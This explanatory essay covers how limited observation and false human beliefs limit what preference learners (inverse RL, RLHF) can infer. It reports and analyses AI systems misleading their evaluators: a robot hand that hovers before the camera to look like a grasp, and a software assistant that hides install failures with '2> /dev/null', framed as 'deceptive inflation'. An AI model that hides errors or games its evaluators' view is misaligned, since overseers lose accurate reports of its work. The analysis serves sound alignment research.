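# How limited observation and human beliefs restrict what preference learners can learn

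## What a preference learner does and why it needs varied feedback

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person values from their actions or judgements. Engineers build such systems for tasks whose goal nobody can write down well. Few people could give a formula for good driving or for a helpful answer, but many can drive, and most can say which of two answers they prefer. Economists study a similar problem under the name of revealed preference, using a shopper's purchases as evidence of their tastes.

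How much a preference learner can find out depends partly on the amount of feedback and partly on whether the things the person may care about vary separately in that feedback. If two of them always rise and fall together, the person's choices are the same whichever one matters, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't help. Sometimes the world offers no example of one without the other. In other cases the examples exist, but a camera or log doesn't show the difference, or the person judging has a false belief about it.

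Feedback comes in two main forms. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes a person, called the demonstrator, and searches for a goal that would explain their actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave this problem its standard form. In reward learning from comparisons, a person called the evaluator looks at two pieces of behaviour, usually a machine's, and picks the better one. Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use this second method as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

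### What unlimited comparisons can fix

Both methods describe a task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the person or machine acts, and a new state follows. A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of the task, step by step. A reward function gives each step a number for how good it is to the person. The return function adds these numbers up over a whole trajectory, usually shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

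G(trajectory) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

To work back from choices to returns, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice: people pick the better option more often the larger the difference in value. For two trajectories,

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(β × (G(first) − G(second))),

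where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, an evaluator picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time when their returns differ by one unit and 88% of the time when they differ by two. When the returns are equal it is a coin toss. For demonstrators, the same model applies to single actions, each valued by the return the person can expect after taking it.

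Suppose the evaluator sees everything that happens and compares every pair of trajectories so often that the learner knows each choice frequency exactly. The sigmoid gives a different frequency for each difference in return, so the learner can calculate the difference from the frequency. For example, a frequency of 73% means a difference of one unit. Doing this for every pair gives every difference in return, so assigning an arbitrary return to one trajectory determines the returns of all the others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in a general setting that unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories determine the return function up to an additive constant. The return function is therefore called identifiable, meaning that unlimited feedback of this kind determines it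 uniquely, apart from differences that do not matter.

The constant is one of those differences. Adding ten to the return of every trajectory adds ten to the expected return of every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. If the learner does not know β, it also cannot determine the scale of the returns, which is equally harmless. The reward function is less certain than the return, because different reward functions can give every trajectory the same return. For example, one can add a bonus for entering some state and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. This ambiguity is also harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it.

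The result relies on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who always picked the better trajectory would show the learner only how the trajectories rank. Suppose the worst of three trajectories has a return of 0 and the best has 10. The ranking doesn't determine whether the middle one is worth 1 or 9, and hence whether a policy that always produces it is better than one that produces each of the other two half the time. The learner uses the error rate to estimate the size of the differences in return. These estimates are only as good as the assumed pattern of errors, and real people do not follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. How much the learner can identify also depends on the model of choice. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work in which a model based on regret identifies the reward better than one based on the return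 of short stretches of behaviour.

### Flats that are always larger and quieter together

The result above needs comparisons between all possible trajectories. A toy example shows what goes wrong when the comparisons are less varied.

Someone is looking for a flat, and a preference learner watches her compare pairs of them. Her value for a flat is a × size + b × quiet, with both properties on a scale from 1 to 3. In the town where she is looking, every larger flat is also quieter, so the flats on offer score (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One step up the scale always adds a + b to the value. If she takes the better of two neighbouring flats 73% of the time, the learner can conclude that a + b = 1 (with β = 1), and nothing else. Here are four people who would make identical choices in this town, and what each would do with a flat that breaks the pattern:

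| Weight on size (a) | Weight on quiet (b) | Picks (2, 2) over (1, 1) | Picks large and noisy (3, 1) over small and quiet (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | over 99% |

The person in the last row dislikes quiet and puts up with it for the space. A million more comparisons from the same town would let the learner estimate a + b more precisely, but would not distinguish her from the other three. A modest number of comparisons between a large noisy flat and a small quiet one would distinguish her, because the values of those two flats differ by 2a − 2b, which gives the learner a second equation, enough to solve for both a and b.

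No comparison here tests the effect of raising a and lowering b by the same amount. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that, like this one, would leave all the feedback unchanged. It is often one or more directions in the space of possible values. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Whether it does harm depends on how the learner is used. It does no harm if the learner only recommends flats in this town, because all the candidates rank the local flats alike. But in a town with large flats above nightclubs, the feedback would give the learner no basis for judging those flats.

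A strong correlation between two properties is nearly as bad as a perfect one, and much more common. Suppose one comparison in 200 requires a choice between size and quiet. Then 10,000 comparisons contain 50 that bear on the trade-off, and 50 choices estimate a frequency near one half only to within about seven percentage points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same difficulty in the preference data for language models. Work-related questions tend to draw formal answers, so the data contain few informal answers to professional questions and little evidence of how people would judge one. Companies often collect such data opportunistically, from users who write the question and then rate the answers, so the mix of cases depends on users' habits. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend intervening to change one property of a response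 while leaving the rest alone, which in the town would mean building a large noisy flat.

### Why one environment is seldom enough

When a preference learner relies on demonstrations, the demonstrator's surroundings limit which trade-offs it can observe. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze. From every starting square, the demonstrator takes a shortest path to a place x and stays there. x may be the only place with value, or another place, y, may have some value too, though less than x, and the demonstrator passes through it where a shortest path allows. The observed routes fit both explanations, so the learner has to see the demonstrator in a maze with different walls to tell them apart. In one rearranged maze, the demonstrator's behaviour shows that y has value. In another, the demonstrator goes to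 y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which gives information about how much y is worth relative to x.

Ng and Russell had already worked out which rewards fit observed behaviour in a single environment. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks has at least as high an expected return as each alternative. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the rewards that fit the behaviour form a region with flat faces. The region always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to every outcome.

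Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and handled it by choosing a reward from the region that most clearly distinguishes the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Researchers still do much the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints that exclude some of the empty explanations, then selects a reward under which the demonstrators outperform a policy known to be poor by as much as possible. This is reasonable for reproducing good behaviour but weaker for finding out what the person wants, because the designer's rule, rather than anything the person did, determines which reward is chosen from the region.

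Amin and Singh suggest ignoring two harmless ambiguities that no experiment can resolve. A reward can't be distinguished from the same reward in different units or with a constant added, and total indifference can't be ruled out. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and better experiments can resolve it. If the experimenter can set up any environment at all, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. The experimenter first has the demonstrator choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until the best and worst states are known. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, halving the range of possible odds each time until the demonstrator is close to indifferent. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this takes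 roughly twenty environments. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes, by contrast, the best method that used one maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average, where the largest reward was 10.

Under other assumptions, even fewer environments are enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studied demonstrators whose choices are random in a known way, much as in the Boltzmann model. It found that two environments typically suffice if they differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, or in how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) showed how to check whether environments differ enough by computing the rank of a matrix. It also found a case where no number of environments is enough. If part of the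 state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, the learner can't fully determine the reward however many demonstrators it observes. For example, a love of sunshine adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so it doesn't affect the demonstrator's choices and the learner can't detect it. This becomes a problem if someone asks the learner for advice on where to live, because that choice does affect how much sunshine they get.

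Leftover ambiguity of this sort does most damage when a learned reward is used in a new setting. Suppose a reward that depends on both an action and its outcome is learned from demonstrations in one environment, then used in another where some actions have different odds of leading to each outcome. Skalse and colleagues showed that, whatever expected reward we choose for those actions in the second environment, some reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly will produce it. This problem can arise when a robot is trained in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong.

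*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point in terms similar to the flats example. It describes each trajectory by its features, such as distance to the goal or contact with lava, and looks at the directions spanned by the feature differences between the trajectories possible in an environment. If a second environment adds a direction that the first lacks, even unlimited ideal feedback in the first leaves more than one possible reward. The type of feedback also matters. With a budget of five items in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, since each one implies that the demonstrator's route was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because an evaluator can rank any two trajectories, including poor ones that no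 competent demonstrator would produce.

Larian and colleagues then tested a procedure that first picks environments that together cover all the available directions, then picks the feedback within them. They generated 50 layouts in each of two simulated worlds and held ten back for testing. Rewards learned from the chosen environments and feedback produced perfect or near-perfect behaviour in the unseen layouts, while the same amount of randomly drawn feedback did clearly worse. In the lava world, random comparisons did even worse than emergency stops, a type of feedback that carries little information in theory. This is because two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, whereas people press the stop button just before the lava, where the largest penalty lies. The experiment assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward and picks examples to convey it. A learner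 that has to guess which environments would be informative would probably gain less.

### From the event to the feedback

All these cures take for granted that the person sees the variety once it exists. Feedback, however, comes at the end of a chain. First something happens. An observation channel, such as a camera, a log or a summary, turns the event into what the person sees. The person forms a belief about what happened, and the action or judgement follows from that belief. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build the chain into the formula for choice. The evaluator still chooses in the Boltzmann way, but compares expected returns under their belief instead of actual returns:

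P(first preferred) = sigmoid(β × (expected return of the first, given what the evaluator saw − the same for the second)).

The evaluator's beliefs can take the form of a belief matrix, a table of the probabilities the evaluator assigns to each trajectory given each observation. They can also take the coarser form of feature beliefs, which record only how strongly the evaluator believes each relevant property is present.

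Variety can be lost at each link. In the town where large flats are always quiet, it is missing from the events. If the town has flats of every kind but the woman compares them using listings that give floor area and leave out noise, the variety is lost in the observation channel, because a large flat on a motorway looks identical to a large flat on a park. If the listings do give noise in decibels, but she can't interpret the figures and assumes that big flats have thick walls, she believes both flats are quiet. The variety is then lost in her beliefs, even though the information reached her.

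If she assumes in both of these cases that larger means quieter, her choices again depend only on a + b. The ambiguity is the same as before, but the last section's remedy of adding large noisy flats to the list does not help, because she will judge them as large quiet ones. She would have to visit the flats or learn what the decibel figures mean.

Demonstrators are subject to the same chain, since people act on what they believe about their surroundings. The learner also makes its own observations and may see more than the person does, which can lead to a worse mistake.

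### Missing information and misread information

Suppose the town has flats of every kind. The woman cares only about quiet (a = 0 and b = 1), and she believes that larger flats are quieter. The learner has accurate noise measurements for every flat and assumes that she has them too.

She compares the large noisy flat (3, 1) with the small quiet one (1, 3). She believes they are (3, 3) and (1, 1), so she picks the large one 88% of the time. The learner interprets 88% as a difference of two units and, using the true features, infers that 2a − 2b = 2. It has already inferred that a + b = 1 from flats that do fit her belief. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which would mean that she cares about size and not at all about noise. This is the reverse of her actual preferences. The learner would reach the same estimate for every person in the table above if they shared her belief, and more comparisons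 would only make it more confident in that estimate.

This error is misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes feedback arises and how it actually does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formalizes the difference between misspecification and ambiguity. Let g be the real process that turns a person's reward into data, and f the process the learner assumes. The learner settles on a reward that would produce the observed data under f. If f and g are the same and several rewards would produce that data, the problem is ambiguity, because the data lacks the information needed to tell those rewards apart. If f and g differ, the learner misinterprets the data and may identify a single reward that is wrong.

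The two problems need different fixes. If an engineer corrects the learner's model to allow for the woman's belief about large flats, the false conclusion goes away. This leaves a + b = 1, with the split between size and quiet still unknown. That is an improvement, because a learner that detects this uncertainty can ask a question or hold off on choosing a noisy flat for her. But the split can't be determined from these choices, even with a perfectly accurate model of her beliefs.

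Skalse and Abate found that the standard models of choice tolerate some kinds of error but are very sensitive to others. Even a mild mistake about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann for learning a person's way of choosing and their values from the same data. A learner that looks for the simplest joint explanation of both can always find degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the values wrong. The learner therefore needs some information about what the person believed from a source other than their choices.

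## A robot hand judged through one camera

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of short videos. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on screen, so the evaluators approved of it. The example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about an early system for training neural networks on human comparisons. The post illustrates the failure with two sentences and an animation, but doesn't include how many clips the evaluators judged or how often they were fooled.

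### What the evaluators saw and what the researchers changed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper that accompanied the post, describes the method. A policy begins by acting at random. An evaluator watches two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The researchers fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward at each step, so that the clips the evaluator prefers tend to have higher total rewards. They use the sigmoid formula from the previous section and assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The policy then trains on the predicted reward and produces new clips for the evaluator. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

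The new clips matter because a policy can exploit mistakes in the reward model. When the researchers used only clips from the start of training, one policy for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. An evaluator who sees such a rally can rate it lower. The robot hand didn't get this correction because its clips looked more like successful grasps as the policy got better at hovering.

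The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth.

In the paper's own simulated robot tasks, evaluators also couldn't see torque directly in the videos. The standard versions of these tasks penalize large torques, meaning forceful use of the joints, so the researchers removed the penalty. This made the test of the method fairer, but an evaluator who did want a robot to go easy on its joints would have had trouble conveying this through the clips.

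### Two features and one equation

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) attributes the failure to what the evaluators believed. In its model, an evaluator judges a clip by adding up the values she places on its features, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The robot hand example needs only two features. Let R₁ be the value she places on the hand being lined up with the ball on screen, and R₂ the value she places on the hand touching the ball. She cares only about touching, so her true values are (R₁, R₂) = (0, 1).

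Suppose that whenever the hand is lined up with the ball, she gives a probability of 0.8 to its touching the ball. Her beliefs about the three possible situations are then as follows, with the feature for being lined up first and the feature for touching second:

| What the hand is doing | True features | Her beliefs with the front camera | Her beliefs with a side camera added |
|---|---|---|---|
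| Away from the ball | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hovering in front of it | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Gripping it | (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

With only the front camera, every clip of the hand lined up with the ball is worth R₁ + 0.8R₂ to her, and a clip of the hand away from the ball is worth zero. Her true values are (R₁, R₂) = (0, 1), so the difference is 0.8 and she picks the lined-up clip 69% of the time (with β = 1). From this the learner can infer that R₁ + 0.8R₂ = 0.8. Her true values satisfy this equation, but so do (0.8, 0), the values of someone who wants the hand lined up but doesn't care whether it touches anything.

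As with the flats, more clips of the same kind don't help. Directly comparing hovering with gripping doesn't help either, because she believes the same thing about both and picks each half the time, whatever her values are.

Her reasoning is sound. If the hand is gripping the ball in four out of five lined-up clips, 0.8 is the right probability to assign from the picture alone. A flawless evaluator would give the same answers, and a learner that knew about the 0.8 and had unlimited computing power would still have one equation for two unknowns.

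The 2017 learner did not model the evaluators' beliefs. If its reward model used the simulator's record of positions, as in the paper's other robot tasks, it could distinguish hovering from gripping even though the evaluators could not. It would then have inferred that hovering and gripping each earned 0.8, so R₁ = 0.8 and R₂ = 0. The learner was misspecified, like the one that assumed the flat-hunter knew the noise levels. Hovering is presumably easier than gripping, so training on these values gives a policy no incentive to grip.

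Lang and Forré propose assigning the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believes she saw. This would have helped here, even with the ambiguity unresolved. On the line R₁ + 0.8R₂ = 0.8, hovering is worth 0.8 − 0.8R₂ and gripping is worth 0.8 + 0.2R₂, so gripping is at least as good unless R₂ is negative. An engineer who assumes that the evaluator doesn't mind the hand touching the ball can therefore train the hand to grip, but the clips can't confirm that assumption. Someone with values (1.6, −1), who wants the hand held in front of a freshly painted ball, would give identical feedback, and a hand trained under the engineer's assumption would smear the paint.

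With a side camera, the learner can recover R₁ from comparisons between hovering and the hand being away, and R₂ from comparisons between gripping and hovering. An evaluator who cares only about touching will be indifferent between hovering and the hand being away, and will pick gripping over hovering 73% of the time. An evaluator with values (0.8, 0) will pick hovering over the hand being away 69% of the time, and will be indifferent between hovering and gripping.

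Even an imperfect extra view makes more data useful. Suppose a faint depth cue raises her belief that the hand is touching the object to 0.85 for real grips and lowers it to 0.75 for hovering. She will then prefer the grip 52.5% of the time. Telling that from a coin toss with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 comparisons, against about 20 with the side camera. The learner also needs the values of both beliefs. If it treats her feedback as if she saw exactly what happened, it will value hovering at 0.75 and gripping at 0.85. Assuming a failed attempt is worth nothing, it will then choose to hover whenever an attempted grip has less than an 88% chance of succeeding. So for a learner like the one in 2017, the white lines had to make evaluators nearly certain about depth.

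Another option is to keep the same picture but change the evaluator's beliefs. If a technician tells her that this version of the hand almost never grips, the probability she assigns to touching might fall to 0.1. Her feedback would then depend on R₁ + 0.1R₂, which gives the learner a second equation if it knows what she was told. Her beliefs need to vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur, a condition that Lang and Forré prove in general.

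### Demonstrations with missing parts

In the hand experiment, the evaluators could see only what the camera showed. When a robot learns from demonstrations, by contrast, the demonstrator knows what they are doing, but the robot's sensors often miss part of it.

Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, studied a robot that must slip past two others patrolling the corridors of a building. It watches from a spot where it can see only part of their routes, infers what they are trying to do and predicts where they will be. It infers their goals by adjusting the weight on each feature of the reward until the predicted behaviour shows as much of that feature as the observed behaviour. The comparison covers only the visible parts of the routes. If a feature matters only in a hidden corridor, there is no observed amount to match,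 so the data do not determine its weight.

Later methods consider everything that could have happened in the gaps. For a candidate reward R, the learner calculates

P(visible part | R) = Σ P(visible part, hidden part | R),

where the sum runs over every possible hidden part. It then looks for the reward that makes the visible part most probable. The learner needs a model of how actions change the world, and a model of how the demonstrator chooses, to calculate the terms in the sum.

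In 2016, Bogert, Lin and colleagues tried a version of this in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, using a robot arm that learned to sort balls by watching a person. Half of the 24 balls were soft clay and had to be handled gently. Cameras recorded the person's movements, but nothing recorded the force of the grip. The learner starts with a guess at the reward, works out how probable each kind of grip is given that guess and the visible movements, and uses those probabilities to average the features over the possible grips. It then fits a new reward to the averages and repeats until the reward stops changing.

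A learner that ignored the gap used a firm grip throughout and damaged 11 of the 24 balls. The averaging method damaged none and did as well as a learner that was given the person's grip. Both learned from a single demonstration.

The averaging method could do this because gentle grabs take longer on average, and the cameras recorded the timing. Suppose four in five gentle grabs are slow, but only one in five firm grabs are, and the person grabs every clay ball slowly. A learner that starts at 50% will raise its estimate of the probability of a gentle grip to 80%. If it uses each estimate as the starting point for the next round, the estimate will rise to 94% and then 98%. If gentle and firm grabs took equally long and nothing else in the recording distinguished them, the estimate would stay at 50% in every round, and the learner would be in the same position as the evaluator watching through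 the front camera.

An observer can also learn about hidden steps from the steps before and after them. In a simulation by Bogert and colleagues, a drone follows a fugitive who sometimes disappears under forest cover. The points where the fugitive enters and leaves the forest help the drone infer the route in between. With forest in fixed places, the averaging method's error fell to zero as the drone observed more journeys, while the method that ignored the gaps kept making mistakes.

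Real sensors also misread what they do see. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, added a model of these errors and tested it on a robot that learned to sort blemished onions from good ones. People walking past blocked the camera about four times per demonstration. If they blocked it as the worker put an onion down, the robot couldn't see whether the onion went into the bin or back on the conveyor. The vision system also misread the scene about 30% of the time. After 12 demonstrations, the robot put 25 onions in the bin, of which 23 were blemished, and missed 7 blemished ones. With an extended version of the 2016 method, it binned 26, of which only 16 were blemished, and missed 9. In simulation, both methods did worse as more of the demonstration was hidden. Suresh and Doshi assumed that the hidden steps and the sensors'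 error rate are known to the learner.

### When the learner's model of the hidden state is wrong

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how much less accurate a reward learned from comparisons becomes when the learner fills gaps in its observations using a bad model of the world. One of their motivating examples is a chatbot that receives a user's text and clicks but can't observe the user's goals or beliefs.

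In this setting, the learner has a log of observations and actions for each trajectory. It keeps a probability for every possible hidden state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then averages the reward features over the hidden states and fits the reward to the evaluator's choices. The updates use a model estimated from data, so they are slightly wrong, and the errors can accumulate.

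Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the errors stay bounded if the world forgets its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two current states, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

and the expected error in the probabilities is then at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error introduced in one step. With α = 0.5, for example, the total is at most twice that amount however long the trajectory.

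This condition is demanding. If κ_Φ is 0.5, then κ_P has to be above 0.6, so any two states must lead to largely the same next states. A robot hand would probably not meet the condition, because physical objects tend to stay near where they were a moment ago. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too conservative when the world is nearly deterministic.

They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the evaluator chooses by the Boltzmann formula using the correct probabilities for the hidden states. The evaluator can therefore be unsure whether the hand is gripping, as long as the probability they assign is correct. This excludes an evaluator who still puts the probability at 0.8 after the hand has stopped gripping altogether, which is closer to what seems to have happened in 2017.

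Under these assumptions, the main theorem bounds the error in the learned reward by the sum of three terms. The first is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second comes from errors in the learner's probabilities, and the third from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the problem solvable when the data barely vary in some direction. Extra comparisons do not directly reduce the last two terms. With the recommended adjustment, both shrink with the square root of the error in the probabilities, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a real learner's error would stop falling at that level.

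Zolnouri and Cayci tested the results on synthetic data, with no human evaluators. To test reward learning, they simulated between 10 and 50,000 comparisons and added errors of a chosen size directly to the features instead of running the whole process. The reward error fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the error in the probabilities was larger. They tested the updating rule separately, on artificial worlds with 20 hidden states. The error in the probabilities rose at first and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

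Even with a perfect model, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the right values. It weights the reward error in each direction by how much the comparisons varied along it. Suppose the learner and the evaluator share the front camera and both correctly assign 0.8 to touching. No comparison varies along the direction from (0.8, 0) to (0, 1), so apart from the small adjustment, an error in that direction adds nothing to the measured error. The learner could have unlimited comparisons, satisfy the bound and still conclude that the evaluator only wants the hand lined up with the ball.

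## An assistant that can hide installation errors

The robot hand's evaluators approved of a miss because it looked like a grasp on camera. A software assistant can also change the record its evaluator reads. Lang and colleagues analyse an assistant that installs software by running commands in a terminal. The evaluator sees only a log of the commands' output, and the assistant can keep a command's error messages out of the log by adding `2> /dev/null`. The example is simple enough that we can calculate what a preference learner would conclude from unlimited comparisons. The learner can go wrong if it assumes the evaluator sees everything, and even if it knows exactly what she sees and believes.

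### Eight trajectories and five logs

The assistant has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs do calculations on the card. Once the drivers are in place, it can stop, try to install CUDA openly, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. Either attempt succeeds with probability p. The evaluator's reward is 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, and −5 for a failed attempt at CUDA, with a further penalty r if the assistant hid the failure. The return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards.

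| What happens after the drivers are in place | True return | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | 1 | Drivers installed |
| Open attempt succeeds | 11 | Drivers installed, CUDA installed |
| Open attempt fails | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA failed |
| Suppressed attempt succeeds | 11 | Drivers installed, CUDA installed |
| Suppressed attempt fails | −4 − r | Drivers installed |

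In three more trajectories, the assistant never installs the drivers. It either stops immediately or tries to install CUDA without them, which always fails, either with a visible error or silently. In total, the eight trajectories produce only five different logs.

The observation function O gives the log that each trajectory produces. Here it is deterministic, so the same events always leave the same log. The belief matrix B describes the opposite step, from the log back to what the evaluator thinks happened. It has a row for each log and a column for each trajectory, and every row adds up to 1. These are the rows for the three logs in the table above:

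| Log | Stopped | Hidden failure | Open failure | Open success | Suppressed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed | 1 − s | s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 1 − w |

The number s is her suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. If G is the list of true returns, the product B·G has one entry for each log, the return she expects after reading it. For the log that mentions only the drivers, this is

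(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r).

She makes Boltzmann-rational choices between logs by comparing these expected returns.

### A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything

Suppose the learner has a full record of each trajectory and assumes that the evaluator has it too. It then assigns each trajectory the return she expects from its log. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return function:

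G_obs(trajectory) = (B·G)(O(trajectory)).

The learner then looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs. Take a success probability of 0.5, a penalty of r = 1 and a suspicion of 0.5. A hidden failure is truly worth −5, but its log looks worth 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 to the evaluator. The three policies compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True expected return | Expected return as it looks to the evaluator |
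|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA openly | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training therefore favours suppressing the errors, although the evaluator would be better off with an open attempt.

How suspicious she must be to prevent this depends only on how the failures look, because successes look the same under both policies. An open failure looks worth −4 and a hidden one 1 − s(5 + r). Hiding looks better when

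1 − s(5 + r) > −4, which means s < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so training favours openness only if an evaluator who reads a log without any mention of CUDA is more than 83% sure that it conceals a failure. The threshold falls as she minds concealment more, to 50% for r = 5 and 20% for r = 20, because even a small suspicion then makes the short log look bad. It doesn't depend on the success probability, since both kinds of attempt fail equally often.

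In this calculation her suspicion stays fixed while the assistant's behaviour changes. Once the assistant suppresses errors every time, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure. If she knew this, she would set s to 1 and correctly value the policy at 3.0. Lang and colleagues prove that, for any policy, an evaluator who knows the policy and the environment completely and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule will judge the policy's value correctly on average. They regard such knowledge as unrealistic.

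### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Let the success probability be 0.1 and her suspicion 0.9, again with r = 1. Attempting CUDA is no longer worthwhile, and the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But stopping leaves the log that she distrusts, so its return appears to her to be 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt has a return of −2.5, which she judges correctly, while a suppressed attempt appears to return −2.86. The learner therefore picks the open attempt, even though it fails nine times out of ten, because its log gives her no reason to suspect a hidden error.

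This learner would not have chosen to stop at any other level of suspicion either. An installation attempt with errors suppressed leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds, so it always looks better than stopping. Whenever the success probability is above zero and below one third, stopping is the best policy, but the learner can't find it.

Lang and colleagues define two errors that cover these cases. A trajectory's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is. Each is zero if the trajectory doesn't look better or worse, respectively. E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of the overestimation and underestimation errors over the trajectories a policy produces. In the first case, half the runs of the suppressed attempt fail, and each failure looks 3 units better than it is, so E⁺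 = 1.5.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and also looks better to the evaluator. The definition doesn't require intent. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy but is truly worse, so reducing the evaluator's underestimation does more harm than good. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

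They prove that if a learner of this kind picks a policy that looks best but isn't truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is truly best but doesn't look best. They assume that the log is a deterministic function of what happened, and that the evaluator makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the returns she expects. They also assume that the learner has unlimited comparisons, treats the evaluator as if she sees everything, and can give each trajectory any return, rather than only sums of step rewards.

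The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so this difference grows, and E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. The same result applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

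The proof is little more than bookkeeping, so the two categories are broader than their names suggest. Suppose options worth 10 and −100 produce the same log, options worth 5 and 4 produce another, and the evaluator considers the two options behind each log equally likely. The first log looks worth −45 and the second 4.5. If the option worth 4 occasionally turns into the one worth −100, the learner picks the option worth 5. This counts as overjustification relative to the option worth 10, even though the learner does nothing to justify its choice and the chosen option is slightly better than it looks. Lang and colleagues also give cases where the learner picks the best option and the evaluator still overestimates it, so a misleading policy isn't always a bad one.

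The theorem also applies when a run's outcome depends partly on luck. In another example from the paper, a run begins by chance in a good or bad state that the evaluator can't see, and the policy controls only what happens next. After a bad start, the best choice is to spend an extra step in a mildly good state, but that step would let the evaluator work out how the run began. The learned policy skips it so that the run looks like one with a better start. After a very good start, the policy takes the extra step even if it is mildly harmful, because it reveals the good start.

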